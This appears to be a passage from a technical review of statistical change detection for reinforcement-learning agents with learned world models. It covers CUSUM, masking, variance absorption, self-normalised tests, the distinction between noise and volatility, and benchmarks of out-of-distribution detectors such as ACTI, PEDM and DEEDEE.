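An agent without a predicted variance can standardise each error by the average and standard deviation of recent errors. If the sample includes the value under test, that value inflates the standard deviation used to judge it. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, give a result that Ronald Shiffler published in 1988. In a sample of n values, no value can be more than

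(n − 1)/√n

sample standard deviations from the sample mean. To see where this comes from, let n − 1 values equal x and let the last one equal x + ny. The mean is x + y, the standard deviation is y√n, and the last value lies (n − 1)y above the mean. Dividing gives the limit, and y cancels, so the size of the outlier makes no difference.

When the mean and sample standard deviation are computed from the same ten values being tested, no value can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, so a rule that flags anything beyond 3 can never flag anything. If the door opens normally nine times and then jams completely, the jam is ten predicted standard deviations from the old model's prediction. But it typically scores only about −2.7 against the mean and standard deviation of all ten attempts, because the jam itself shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation.

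A lasting change is harder to find than a single outlier, because more changed values enter the window. If k of the n values come from after a change, the limit for each of them becomes

√((n − k)/k) × √((n − 1)/n).

| Changed values in a window of ten | Highest possible score for each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.85 |
| 2 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 0.95 |

Iglewicz and Hoaglin's example has eight values between 2.1 and 2.6, plus 8.2 and 8.3. The two outliers have z-scores of only 1.87 and 1.91, whereas a median-based version of the score gives about 26 for both. Statisticians call this masking, and GraphPad's *The problem of masking* shows a standard outlier test that finds one outlier but none after a second appears.

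Leaving the newest values out of the window helps only for a while. Yang's detector compares each loss with 100 earlier values, ending five values before the current one, so changed values begin to enter the window at the sixth value after a change. Suppose the loss jumps by 0.8 standard deviations and stays there. With a fixed baseline, the CUSUM would gain 0.3 per value on average and reach its threshold of 8 after about 27 values. With the moving baseline, the gain shrinks as changed values fill the window. The sum peaks at about 6 on average and then declines, so the detector will often miss the change.

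A baseline that follows the gradual drift of the loss during learning also follows the effect of a slowly stiffening joint, so this design hides slow changes. The middle of the window lies about 55 values behind the current value, so if the loss climbs by less than about one standard deviation per 100 values (10,000 frames), the standardised loss averages less than the 0.5 that the CUSUM subtracts at each step. After 100,000 frames, the loss could be nearly ten standard deviations above its starting level without the sum ever tending to rise.

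### Tests that become weaker as the change gets larger

Some statistical tests are worse at detecting a large change than a smaller one, although window effects suggest that the larger change should at worst be equally hard to detect. *A general approach to the joint asymptotic analysis of statistics from sub-samples* (2013) describes this as a "non-monotonic power problem", in which a test's power (its probability of detecting a real change) can fall as the change grows. It credits the finding to Timothy Vogelsang, who wrote *Sources of nonmonotonic power when testing for a shift in mean* (1998).

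These tests check a complete record for a shift in its mean. They divide a measure of the shift by an estimate of the noise. Because successive readings may be correlated, the estimate includes the covariances between readings one step apart, two steps apart and so on, up to some maximum lag. The total is called the long-run variance. If the test computes it as though the mean were constant, a shift looks like very strong correlation, because readings before the shift lie on one side of the overall mean and readings after it lie on the other.

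Casini, Deng and Perron (2021), in *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification*, derived the size of the error. A change adds the same positive amount to the estimated covariance at every lag, so the error grows with the number of lags included. If the stop is fitted after the first 50 of 100 pushes, the shift adds 0.01 to the variance and about 0.01 to each covariance. Including ten lags at full weight then gives an estimate near 0.22, when the true value is 0.01.

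The power falls because common methods choose the number of lags from the data. A larger shift makes the readings look more correlated, so these methods include more lags. Kejriwal (2009), in *Tests for a mean shift with good size and monotonic power*, explains that the noise estimate then grows faster than the measure of the shift. The figures in the table come from applying one common rule, with weights that decline at longer lags, to the 100 pushes. They are approximate because they ignore random variation.

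| Shift in the door's average opening | Largest lag included | Test statistic with the true variance | Test statistic with the estimated variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 1 | 6 | 5.7 |
| 0.1 m | 2 | 25 | 15 |
| 0.2 m | 6 | 100 | 14 |
| 0.4 m | 13 | 400 | 8 |
| 0.8 m | 28 | 1,600 | 5 |

If the time of the shift is unknown, the test statistic must reach about 9 to keep the false alarm rate at 5%. By this calculation, the test would usually detect a shift of 0.1 m and usually miss one of 0.8 m, although the larger shift would be obvious to anyone watching the door.

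In Kejriwal's simulations, tests that estimated the variance assuming no change followed the same pattern. Their power rose and then fell as the shift grew, for series of 120 and 240 observations and for every strength of correlation he tried. Estimating the variance separately on each side of a suspected shift avoids most of this loss but causes false alarms. When successive readings were strongly correlated, one such test reported a shift in 31% to 46% of series that had none, when it should have done so in 5%. Crainiceanu and Vogelsang, in *Spectral Density Bandwidth Choice*, found the same loss of power in a retrospective test that is also called CUSUM. *Self-Normalization for CUSUM-based Change Detection in Locally Stationary Time Series* (2025) describes the problem in newer tests that avoid choosing a maximum lag, because their numerator and denominator both grow with the shift.

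The loss of power is much smaller with a simpler estimate of the noise. *Studentized U-quantile processes under dependence with applications to change-point analysis* (2015) compared tests that knew the true variance with tests that estimated it. A shift generally inflated the estimate, but this had a rather small effect on power when the estimate was an ordinary variance without covariances. For the 100 pushes, an ordinary variance rises only from 0.01 to 0.02. Absorption seems to become severe when the noise estimate is flexible, and a neural network that can give every state and action its own variance is far more flexible than any of these estimators.

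### Evidence from learned world models

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that changes an environment's rules, lets a world model keep training and records how its predicted variance responds. The closest results come from Yang's walking robot. When gravity doubled or the motors lost half their strength, agents that kept training on all their stored data did not recover within the next 90,000 frames. With weakened motors, their return between 30,000 and 90,000 frames after the change averaged 173, compared with 467 for agents that discarded old data.

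By the end of those runs, about a third of all the frames the agent had seen came from after the change. With that mixture in its memory, the model of the door would have an average z² of about 1.5, too low to trigger many detectors. The robot's slow recovery therefore fits with a model fitted to both the old and new rules. But Yang reported returns but not predicted variances, and a policy that failed to adapt could have recovered just as slowly even with an accurate model.

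## Deciding whether the rule moved or the noise grew

A model that never trains on new data can't adapt to a change, so the agent can keep two copies of its world model, freezing one as a reference and letting the other keep learning. When someone fits the stop, the door's average z² under the reference rises to 5 and stays there, however long the learning copy trains.

The learning copy supplies the alternative that a CUSUM needs. For each new observation, the agent computes

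ℓ = (NLL under the reference) − (NLL under the learning copy)

and adds it to the running sum. In the example of gradient descent in the previous section, the learning copy's own z² looks normal after 125 training steps, when its mean has reached 0.89 m and its variance 0.018. At that point ℓ still averages 1.7 nats per push, close to the 2 nats that a perfect model of the changed door would gain. The television adds almost nothing, because both copies predict the same scatter for it.

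The agent has to score each observation before the learning copy trains on it. The copy's prediction is then a real forecast, so a threshold of |ln α| still keeps the false alarm rate at or below α if the reference is correct. If the copy trained first, it would fit some of the observation's noise, and ℓ would be positive on average even if nothing had changed.

### How long to keep the reference

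A reference that is too old loses to the learning copy simply because it has seen less data. Suppose the agent froze it after n readings of the door. Its mean is then typically wrong by σ/√n, which costs 1/(2n) nats per push. The learning copy's cost keeps shrinking, so after x more pushes of an unchanged door it is ahead by an average of about

½ [x/n − ln(1 + x/n)] nats.

If the reference was frozen after n readings and x readings have followed, the lead is 0.15 nats when x equals n and 1.6 nats when x is five times n. It passes 9.21, the threshold for an α of 0.0001, when x is between 21 and 22 times n. A reference frozen after 100 readings would thus cause a false alarm after about 2,150 pushes. A reasonable limit is to use a frozen reference for five times as many readings as it trained on. Only readings of similar situations count, so a reference with a million training steps may still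 have trained on very few readings relevant to one door.

A reference that is too new has already trained on the change, so new pushes score too low. Slow changes are even harder to detect. Suppose a stiffening hinge makes the door open 0.1 mm less with each push. If the agent replaces its reference every 100 pushes, even an ideal detector accumulates only 0.17 nats of evidence before each replacement. With a fixed reference, it would accumulate 9.21 nats after about 380 pushes, when the door opens 3.8 cm less than it used to.

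The agent should hold each reference for longer than it takes to detect the smallest change worth finding, about 74 pushes for a shift of half a standard deviation. Keeping references of several ages lets it detect both sudden and slow changes, and using three raises the threshold by only ln 3, or 1.1 nats. It should replace a reference only while that reference's running sum is near zero. Once the sum has started to climb, only snapshots from before it was last at zero are likely to predate the change.

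### The predicted variance as a second signal

If a learned noise model predicts more variance after a change, that is evidence of the change. The agent can measure the increase by dividing the learning copy's predicted variance by the reference's for the same stored states and actions. Keeping this set fixed prevents a visit to a noisier room from affecting the ratio.

The television's ratio stays at 1, while the door's ratio rises to about 1.8 in the gradient descent example and falls back as the mean catches up. If two doors had to share one predicted mean, the changed door's ratio would reach 15 and stay there. A variance estimated from n readings is typically off by a fraction of about √(2/n), which is 32% for 20 readings and 14% for 100. A ratio of 1.8 is therefore weak evidence after 20 readings and strong evidence after 100.

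The ratio hardly changes if the mean adapts first, so the agent should also compare the two predicted means. A rule change or a real increase in noise can raise the ratio, so a high ratio doesn't show which one happened.

### Refitting the mean and refitting the variance

Once the agent suspects a change, it can test both explanations on the same recent readings. Starting from the reference's predictions, it adds a constant to the mean to test whether the rule moved, or multiplies the variance by a constant to test whether the noise grew. In each case it picks the constant that makes the readings most probable. An extra adjustable number always improves the fit a little, even when nothing has changed. A standard correction, the Bayesian information criterion, deducts ½ ln n nats from the log-likelihood for each adjustable number, or about 1.5 nats for n = 20 readings.

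The table gives the net gain over the unadjusted reference for 20 readings, leaving out chance variation.

| What happened | Refit the mean | Refit the variance | Refit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening falls from 1.0 m to 0.8 m | 38.5 | 22.4 | 37.0 |
| Variance rises from 0.01 to 0.05 | −1.5 | 22.4 | 20.9 |
| Nothing | −1.5 | −1.5 | −3.0 |

After the stop, shifting the mean scores about 16 nats higher than widening the variance, before the deductions. If the agent refits the variance along with the mean, the extra parameter reduces the advantage to 14.6 nats. When the noise has grown, shifting the mean gives no advantage.

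For a shift of k standard deviations, the advantage of refitting both over refitting the variance alone is

(n/2) ln(1 + k²) − ½ ln n.

A shift of half a standard deviation gives 0.7 nats after 20 readings, which settles nothing, and 8.9 nats after 100.

Jordahn and colleagues' method for adding variances to a finished network does only half of this comparison, because it never adjusts the mean. If it were applied to data from after a change, it would attribute every change to noise.

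A single constant is too crude for a whole world model, because a change may raise some outcomes and lower others. The agent can fit separate corrections for groups of similar states and actions, but it then needs enough readings in each group.

### The sign and order of the errors

The refits can separate the two explanations because the errors differ in sign and order as well as size. Although the average z² under the reference is 5 in both cases, about 98% of the errors are negative after the stop, compared with about half after the noise grows.

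The agent can also multiply each error by the next one. If the errors are independent and centred on zero, the product averages 0. After the stop, it averages 4. If the noise had grown, the average product over 20 pushes would vary by about 1.2 around zero, so 4 is well outside the usual range.

The average of z is more sensitive than the product to a single lasting shift. The product is more useful when errors of both signs cancel. If the door's average opening wanders slowly above and below 1.0 m, the average of z returns to zero, but neighbouring errors still share a sign, so the product is positive on average. If the swing door starts to alternate strictly between left and right, the average product falls from 0 to about −1, while the averages of z and z² stay the same.

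| What happened to the door | Average z² | Average z | Average product of neighbouring errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stop | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| The average opening wanders slowly around 1.0 m | 5 | 0 in the long run | Close to 4 |
| The noise grew | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| An unseen cause moves the opening at random at each push | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are identical. Suppose a new hinge makes the door open 1.2 m in warm air and 0.8 m in cold air, and the air is warm on a random half of the pushes. The errors scatter evenly around the old mean, with no pattern in time. The agent might notice that the openings form two clusters, but a door that opened to one of two widths at random would produce the same clusters. As with the hidden latch, more pushes don't help unless the agent can sense the cause.

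With a thermometer, the agent can fit the errors to the temperature. This reduces the variance from 0.05 to 0.01 and gains about 16 nats over 20 pushes, minus 1.5 for the extra number. If the agent tried 1,000 inputs to find this one, it should subtract another ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, because a longer search makes a chance match more likely. That leaves 7.7 nats in favour of the rule. The learning copy may also find the relevant input by itself, and its errors will then shrink. An agent that has settled on "more noise" should therefore repeat the test whenever it gains a new sensor or more data.

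### Estimating noise and the rate of change together

Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, treat the choice as a problem of inference for people and animals. An outcome equals a hidden true value plus noise, and the true value itself moves a little at each step. They call the variance of the noise stochasticity and the variance of the movement volatility. Writing r for the noise variance, q for the variance of the movement and u for the learner's uncertainty about the true value, the learner updates its estimate m after an error e by

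a = (u + q) / (u + q + r)

m ← m + a e

u ← (1 − a)(u + q).

These are the equations of a Kalman filter, and a is the learning rate. Volatility raises a because old observations go out of date, while noise lowers it because each new observation is less reliable. Both make outcomes vary more, so a learner that looks only at the size of its errors can't tell whether to raise or lower a.

A learner can tell volatility from noise by the order of the outcomes. If q is the volatility and r is the noise variance, the difference between one outcome and the next has a variance of q + 2r, and neighbouring differences have a covariance of −r. The covariance therefore gives r, and subtracting 2r from the variance gives q. Piray and Daw's learner handles the harder case in which q and r change over time. It keeps many guesses about both, runs a Kalman filter for each guess and gives more weight to the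 guesses that predict well.

They also tested learners that held one of the two quantities constant and estimated only the other. The learning rate then moved in the wrong direction. The table uses their equations and simulated values of q and r to show why. Both faulty learners match the variance of the differences, but each can adjust only one of the two quantities.

| q | r | Correct learning rate | Learner that assumes q is always 0.5 | Learner that assumes r is always 1 |
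|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.86 |

When the true value starts to move faster, the learner with a fixed q attributes the extra variation to noise and learns more slowly when it should learn faster. This is variance absorption in a very simple learner. The learner with a fixed r makes the opposite mistake and treats noise as change.

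Piray and Daw use the model to explain a long-known result from animal training. Animals take longer to stop responding after rewards end if the rewards had followed a signal only half the time rather than every time. In the model, the irregular rewards raise the estimate of noise, so each missing reward counts for less. A detector with a large predicted variance is slow to flag a change for the same reason.

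Later experiments give mixed evidence on how well people make the distinction. *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity* (2024) reports two large experiments in which people separated noise from volatility using only their observations. Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, repeated the result with 2,532 people who tried to catch bags dropped by a hidden moving bird. On average, learning rates rose with volatility and fell with noise. But 349 people clearly learned faster when noise increased, 315 clearly learned more slowly when volatility increased, and only 526 met the strict criteria for responding correctly to both. The rest fell in between.

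Pulcu and Browning, in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, found that 70 participants adjusted to volatility but not consistently to noise. Some blocks of the task had high volatility and low noise, and others had the reverse. Outcomes covered a similar range in both, so participants had to use the order of outcomes to tell volatility from noise. An ideal learner reproduced people's behaviour when its estimates of both were coarse, but not when either estimate was removed. A detector that estimates both can therefore fail in a similar way if its estimates are too rough.

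These models assume steady drift, which doesn't describe a one-time change such as somebody fitting a stop. The update that Liakoni and colleagues derived is a closer match for sudden changes, but its result depends strongly on how often changes happen. After an opening of 0.6 m, it gives the fresh start a weight of about 30% if changes come once in 1,000 pushes and about 98% if they come once in ten. A designer who has no idea how often changes happen should rely on several readings rather than one.

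### Self-normalised tests

All these comparisons need a trustworthy noise estimate, which is hard to get when successive errors are correlated, because a shift can inflate the long-run variance. Shao and Zhang (2010), in *Testing for Change Points in Time Series*, avoid estimating the noise at all. Cheng and Chan (2022), in *A General Framework For Constructing Locally Self-Normalized Multiple-Change-Point Tests*, set out the method in full. For n readings and a possible change after reading k, the numerator comes from

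C(k) = (1/√n) × [sum over the first k readings of (reading − overall average)].

The denominator V(k) measures how far running totals stray from a straight line, separately on each side of k:

V(k) = (1/n²) × [A₁² + … + A_k² + B_{k+1}² + … + B_n²].

A_i is the sum of the first i readings minus i times the average of the first k. B_i is the same quantity for the readings after k, counted backwards from the end. The test statistic is the largest value of C(k)²/V(k) over all k. If the noise doubles, C² and V both quadruple, so the ratio stays the same. In long records, correlation between neighbouring readings also scales both by the same factor and cancels.

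Because V treats the two sides separately, a single shift doesn't inflate it at the true moment of change. For the 100 pushes with the stop fitted halfway, V at that moment is about 0.0008 whatever the size of the shift, and the ratio is about 300 for a shift of 0.2 m and 4,800 for one of 0.8 m. Over the same range, the statistic from the previous section's test that estimated the long-run variance fell from about 14 to 5.

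Cheng and Chan simulated series of 200 readings under 24 kinds of correlated noise and ran tests that should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time. A conventional test that estimates the noise level raised one 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the noise, and Shao and Zhang's test raised one 2% to 12% of the time.

Using V reduces the test's power. V doesn't settle on a fixed value as the record grows, so it adds randomness to the ratio, and the threshold has to be higher. *A self-normalized approach to confidence interval construction in time series* (2010) calls this "better size but less power", where size means the false alarm rate. Cheng and Chan found that the conventional test had more power against a single change once they corrected for its false alarms. If the record contains several changes, Shao and Zhang's test also loses power as the changes grow, because at least one side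 of any k then includes a change. Cheng and Chan address this by computing the ratio in windows around each k.

*Location-Adaptive Change-Point Testing for Time Series* (2021) reports that self-normalised tests can lose much of their power when the change comes early or late in the record, because one side then has few readings. An agent that tests a record ending at the present is always looking for a late change, so it faces this loss of power. It can reduce the imbalance by testing a recent window instead of its whole history.

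Repeated testing also raises the false alarm rate. Kutta and Shao (2026), in *Anytime-valid inference for time series via self-normalization*, construct confidence intervals that remain valid however often they are checked, once a long enough initial period has passed. One version needs only a few running totals. An agent could compute such an interval for the average of z under its reference and raise an alarm when the interval excludes zero. The guarantee applies to series that don't change, so it limits false alarms but not the delay in detecting a change. The delay could be long if the record includes many readings from before the change, because the shift then inflates the normaliser. *A likelihood ratio approach to sequential change point detection* (2018) warns that monitoring without separating the data before and after the possible change causes a severe loss of power.

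These tests are most useful when errors are correlated and the reference's variance is doubtful. If the variance has passed its calibration checks, dividing by it is simpler and uses the data better.

### Checking on purpose

The agent can also choose actions that reveal a change quickly. The evidence per step grows with the square of the shift in standard deviations, so the best checks are actions whose outcomes normally vary little. Suppose the agent suspects that its light sensor now reads 5 units too high. Each reading supplies 0.125 nats of evidence with the television on, when the standard deviation is 10, and 1,250 nats with it off, when the standard deviation is 0.1. Repeating the same push helps distinguish a moved rule from increased noise, because each push after the stop adds about 0.8 nats to the gap between the two explanations. An action can reveal only the changes that affect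 its outcome, so the agent needs checks in several parts of its environment.

Checks take time away from the agent's task. Chen, Banerjee and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (2023), using a simulated shop that orders stock each morning and sells to a random number of customers. The agent learned an ordering policy from its profits. It then recorded the mean and standard deviation of its daily profit over 100 days and kept them fixed as a very small reference model. A CUSUM compared later profits with these values.

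The policy that earned the most was poor at detecting change. When demand is low, the agent keeps little stock. It can't sell more than it has, so a rise in demand barely shows in its sales. Keeping the shop full reveals the rise but leaves unsold goods that cost money to store. The false alarm rate was about 1% or less under both policies.

| Average customer demand per day | Average delay with the learned policy (days) | Average delay with a full shop (days) |
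|---|---|---|
| Rises from 2 to 4 | 175 | 19 |
| Rises from 2 to 3 | 344 | 63 |
| Falls from 4 to 1.8 | 228 | 96 |
| Falls from 3 to 1 | 165 | 49 |

The table uses one sensitivity setting for each change. With other settings, the full shop's advantage was sometimes much smaller. For the fall from 3 to 1, one setting gave 22 days against 17.5.

Chen and colleagues combined the policies with two thresholds. While the sum is below the lower one, the agent follows its learned policy. Above it, the agent keeps the shop full and stops updating what it has learned. It returns to its learned policy if the sum falls back below the lower threshold, and declares a change if the sum passes the upper one. When demand fell from 4 to 1.8, the agent earned more with two thresholds than with one at almost every point after the change. Pausing the learning also keeps the agent from adapting to suspicious data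 before it has decided whether a change has occurred.

The shop was a favourable case because one checking policy was best for every change in demand considered, and every change affected profits. An agent with a world model can look for checks itself by searching for familiar actions with low predicted variance. With a lower threshold of 3 nats, an unchanged door would trigger checks at most about once in 20 pushes, and the sum would usually fall back within a push or two.

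### When growth in the noise calls for a response

An increase in scatter counts as a real change, so a detector should report it even when no hidden rule explains it. Whether the agent should also behave differently depends on its task. If a television's static gets stronger and the agent doesn't use the picture, the agent only needs to update its predicted variance.

Suppose a robot needs a door to open at least 0.7 m, and each push opens it 1.0 m on average. With a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the door opens too little about once in 740 pushes. If the variance rises from 0.01 to 0.05 m², that happens about once in 11 pushes, even though the average is unchanged. The robot should then check the gap before driving through or choose another route.

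When the mean has moved, as it does after the stop, old readings mislead the model and the agent should discard or discount them. When only the noise has grown, the agent should keep the old readings because they are still the best evidence about the average. A thousand of them give the average to within about 3 mm, while 20 new ones give it only to within 5 cm. The agent should refit only the variance and learn more slowly from each new outcome.

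If the noise grew, the agent needs a new reference with the wider variance, which makes the next change harder to detect. If somebody then fits the stop to the noisier door, each push supplies only 0.4 nats of evidence, and the alarm takes about 23 pushes instead of 5. Any input that explains part of the new scatter would reduce that delay, so the agent has reason to keep looking for one.

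## Testing a detector on noise and on change

Most published tests of change detectors start from a nearly predictable environment, change something and measure how well the detector responds. These tests can't show whether dividing prediction errors by a predicted variance helps, because the environment has hardly any noise. A useful test needs an element that stays noisy throughout, with changes both to that element and to others near it.

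### Four conditions

The room with the television and the door can serve as the test environment. The agent should be able to switch the television on and off, because otherwise a detector with one constant variance per reading would do as well as one that predicts the variance for each state and action. After training the world model in the unchanged room, the designer runs the detector in four conditions:

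- The television flickers as before and nothing changes.
- Somebody fits the stop to the door while the television flickers as before.
- The television's average brightness falls from 50 to 40, and its standard deviation stays at 10.
- The television's variance doubles, and its average stays at 50.

The table below compares two scores by AUROC (called AUC in earlier sections). An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figures are calculated for single steps with the television on, using a frozen model with accurate variances. The unchanged room has no row because it has no changed steps.

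| Change | Total squared error | Sum of squared normalised errors |
|---|---|---|
| Stop fitted to the door | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Television's average brightness falls from 50 to 40 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Television's variance doubles | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Successive frames become similar, with the same average and variance | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Normalising helps only with the stop. When the television changes, the squared error does slightly better, because it consists almost entirely of the television's error, while the normalised sum also includes the door's noise. A benchmark whose changes mostly add noise will therefore make normalising look useless. The last row shows a harder case of a change inside the noise, which no score computed from each step separately can detect. The average product of neighbouring errors can detect it.

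To check for variance absorption, the designer should run each condition once with a frozen model and once with a model that keeps training. Small shifts are the most revealing, because the model can adapt to much of the shift before even a good detector raises an alarm. Repeating the door test with the television unplugged also helps, because a detector that handles noise well should need about as many pushes in both cases.

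### What each measure exposes

The designer measures the time between false alarms by running the detector in the unchanged room. This run exposes predicted variances that are too small and extreme errors that are more common than the model assumes. The designer should count alarms separately with the television on and off, since a combined count can look right when there are too many alarms in one case and too few in the other. The run also has to be long, because a detector that raises no alarm in n steps could still have a false alarm rate of about 3/n. It therefore takes about 30,000 steps without an alarm to show that false alarms come less than once in 10,000 steps.

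Predicted variances that are too large, variances that widen after a change, and scores that add up too many irrelevant readings all show up as longer detection delays. Delays are comparable only between detectors with the same false alarm rate. A detector that ignored its input and raised an alarm on a random 5% of steps would "detect" every change after about 20 steps on average. The designer should also report how often a change raised no alarm. Many studies record the remaining length of the episode as the delay in those cases, which makes the average delay depend on episode length.

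AUROC needs no threshold, so it shows whether a score carries any information about the change, but it doesn't show whether the score is well scaled. If all the predicted variances are ten times too large, every normalised score shrinks by the same factor and the AUROC stays the same, although a detector with a fixed threshold may never raise an alarm. AUROC also doesn't account for evidence that builds up over time. It is only 0.82 for the stop, but after ten pushes the summed scores from before and after the change hardly overlap.

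### Comparing each run with an unchanged twin

Prediction errors often drift during an episode even if nothing changes, for example because a robot touches the ground near the end. If an experimenter compares the steps after a change with the steps before it, a detector gets credit for detecting this drift. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, remove this effect with matched-time evaluation. They run the same policy twice from the same random seed, once with the change and once without, and compare each score after the change with the score at the same step of the unchanged run.

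One study tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of change, each starting a third of the way through the episode. One detector measured how quickly neighbouring trajectories move apart. Its average AUROC was 0.90 when steps were compared within an episode, but 0.54 when each step was compared with the same time step in an unchanged twin episode. As a check, the researchers took unchanged episodes and labelled the later steps as changed. The same detector separated the earlier steps from the later ones with an AUROC of 0.81, and five others, including PEDM, scored between 0.64 and 0.68. PEDM, which scores each step by its distance to the nearest sampled prediction, fell only from 0.94 to 0.87 when compared with the twin episodes, and was the best of the eight.

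PEDM was also the slowest to raise an alarm. It took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334, because Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score it gave to held-out normal data. A detector that used statistics of recent readings had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.84 but took only 49 steps. For a change that altered the lander's motion only when it fired its main engine, PEDM had the best AUROC, 0.64, but never raised an alarm.

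Matched-time evaluation compares the two runs at the same step, but the agent may be in a different state in each run once a change affects what it does. Suppose a door jams and the agent stays in front of a noisy television, while in the unchanged run it walks through to a quiet corridor. Raw prediction error is then higher in the changed run, so a detector that uses it gets a high AUROC by responding to the television's noise rather than to the jammed door. A test with lasting noise should therefore replay the same actions in both runs, or compare only steps with the same state and action.

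### ACTI and its ablations

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, a later study by the same team, applies matched-time evaluation on a larger scale. It tests fifteen detectors in six simulated environments (a lunar lander, a swinging two-link arm, three walking or running robots and a simplified Breakout), with ten separately trained policies per environment.

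The study's own detector, ACTI, trains one network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and another to predict the step backwards. For each step it takes the difference between the two log-likelihoods, subtracts the normal average and divides by the normal standard deviation for that point in the episode. It then averages the absolute values over the last 20 steps.

The main results average over the four changes that the researchers could apply in a controlled way in all six environments: noise added to the readings, readings that randomly dropped to zero, readings that shifted and scattered more widely, and a stuck actuator.

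| Detector | Average AUROC | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 11.1 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 12.5 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 27.1 |
| CUSUM on raw state readings | 0.740 | 182.5 |

At the thresholds used, nearly all the detectors raised an alarm on about 5% of normal steps. Random alarms at that rate would have a delay of about 20 steps, so a delay of 11 or 12 is only a modest improvement on chance. PEDM's delay was far shorter than the 272 steps in the earlier benchmark. The lower threshold probably explains much of this gap, although the environments and changes also differed.

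The low score for CUSUM is weak evidence against the method, because this version added up how far each reading strayed from its normal average without predicting the reading from the state and action. A CUSUM on likelihood ratios would use much more of the information.

Ensemble disagreement scored high for a method that doesn't use the outcome, because three of the four changes corrupted the readings that the models take as input, which made those inputs unfamiliar. When the researchers instead made every movement of the lunar lander larger, disagreement had an AUROC of only 0.54, compared with 0.79 for PEDM and 0.81 for ACTI.

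Removing or replacing parts of ACTI showed where its performance came from:

| Difference | Change in AUROC | Change in delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over 20 steps instead of using one | +0.040 | +4.0 |
| Calibrating separately for each step of the episode instead of once overall | +0.009 | −16.4 |
| Including the action in the predictions | +0.010 | −6.4 |
| Adding the backward network | −0.002 | +2.2 |

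The first two rows are for medium-sized changes, and the others average over all sizes. The gain from smoothing is about as large as ACTI's lead over PEDM, which scores each step separately. A smoothed PEDM might therefore have come close to ACTI.

ACTI-Forward, the version without the backward network, did about as well as the full method, with no statistically significant difference in AUROC. It was also faster, and the researchers recommend it over the full method. In an early pilot that used a single policy and compared steps within an episode, the gain from including the action was 0.09, nine times the later figure. Eight of the fifteen detectors, including ACTI and PEDM, also falsely detected changes in unchanged runs when the researchers labelled the later steps as changed.

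The study doesn't show whether a state-dependent variance helps, because none of the detectors it compared scored the error against a variance predicted for the current state and action. ACTI-Forward describes its prediction errors with a single covariance matrix for all states and actions. The standard deviation it divides by varies with the step of the episode, which is a poor substitute for state dependence if the agent can switch on a television at any time. PEDM's networks predict a variance for each state and action, but its score doesn't divide by that variance.

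The environments could hardly have shown such a gain anyway, because none of them contained a noisy TV. The only lasting randomness the researchers describe adding was mild. They replaced 5% of actions with random ones in some environments, and added small amounts of noise to the robots' actions and movements in the others. Strong noise appeared only as a change to detect, and the room calculations above suggest that normalising brings no advantage in that case.

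### Changes inside the noise

Nasvytis and colleagues included lasting noise in their tests of correlated noise. They trained each agent with random noise already present, at one of three strengths that reduced its reward by about 1%, 25% or 50%. At a random moment in the test, the noise became correlated while its magnitude stayed the same, as in the last row of the room's table.

In the simplest test, the agent observed only noise. PEDM had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.51, and a CUSUM on its scores raised no alarm in 200 steps. The researchers' own detector, DEXTER, computes hundreds of statistics over the last ten values of each reading and checks how unusual they are. It had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.89, and a CUSUM on its scores raised an alarm after 20 to 28 steps, with a threshold meant to give a false alarm in 1% of unchanged episodes.

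DEEDEE, the detector of Aljaafari and colleagues, needs only two statistics per reading. One is the average of the last ten values. The other measures how similar the latest value is to the earlier ones in the window:

k = c × exp(−D / w²),

where D is the sum of the squared differences between the latest value and the earlier ones, and c and w are constants. DEEDEE learns the normal range of both statistics, so steady noise doesn't raise its score. It trained in about two seconds, compared with four minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

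Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why the detector detects correlated noise without measuring correlation. The reason may be that correlation makes the average over a window of frames vary more. If the television's frames are independent, the average brightness of ten frames has a standard deviation of about 3.2. If each frame has a correlation of 0.95 with the one before, that standard deviation rises to about 9.2, although single frames vary as much as before. The window average therefore often leaves its normal range.

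Neither DEXTER nor DEEDEE considers the agent's action, and both can do badly when the rules change. These AUROCs come from the test results of Aljaafari and colleagues for simulated control tasks:

| Change | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole: medium noise on the readings becomes correlated | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Reaching with an arm: actions strongly rescaled | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
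| Reaching with an arm: a large offset added to actions | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

In these examples, PEDM detects the rule changes and the other two detect the change in the noise. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. One way would be to compute DEEDEE's two statistics on normalised errors instead of raw readings. This would take the action into account and detect patterns over time.

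Both papers compared steps from before and after the change within the same episode, so their AUROCs may partly reflect drift, although the random timing of the changes should reduce this effect. The tests also never combine lasting strong noise with a rule change elsewhere, so they don't cover the case of the stop beside a flickering television.

### Counting only impossible observations

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that case. Its benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, 17 of which behave randomly. A person or an AI model first explores a world without any reward and can reset it at any time. In the change-detection task, the player then enters a copy of the world in which one rule changes at some point, and has to name the first step at which the change is visible.

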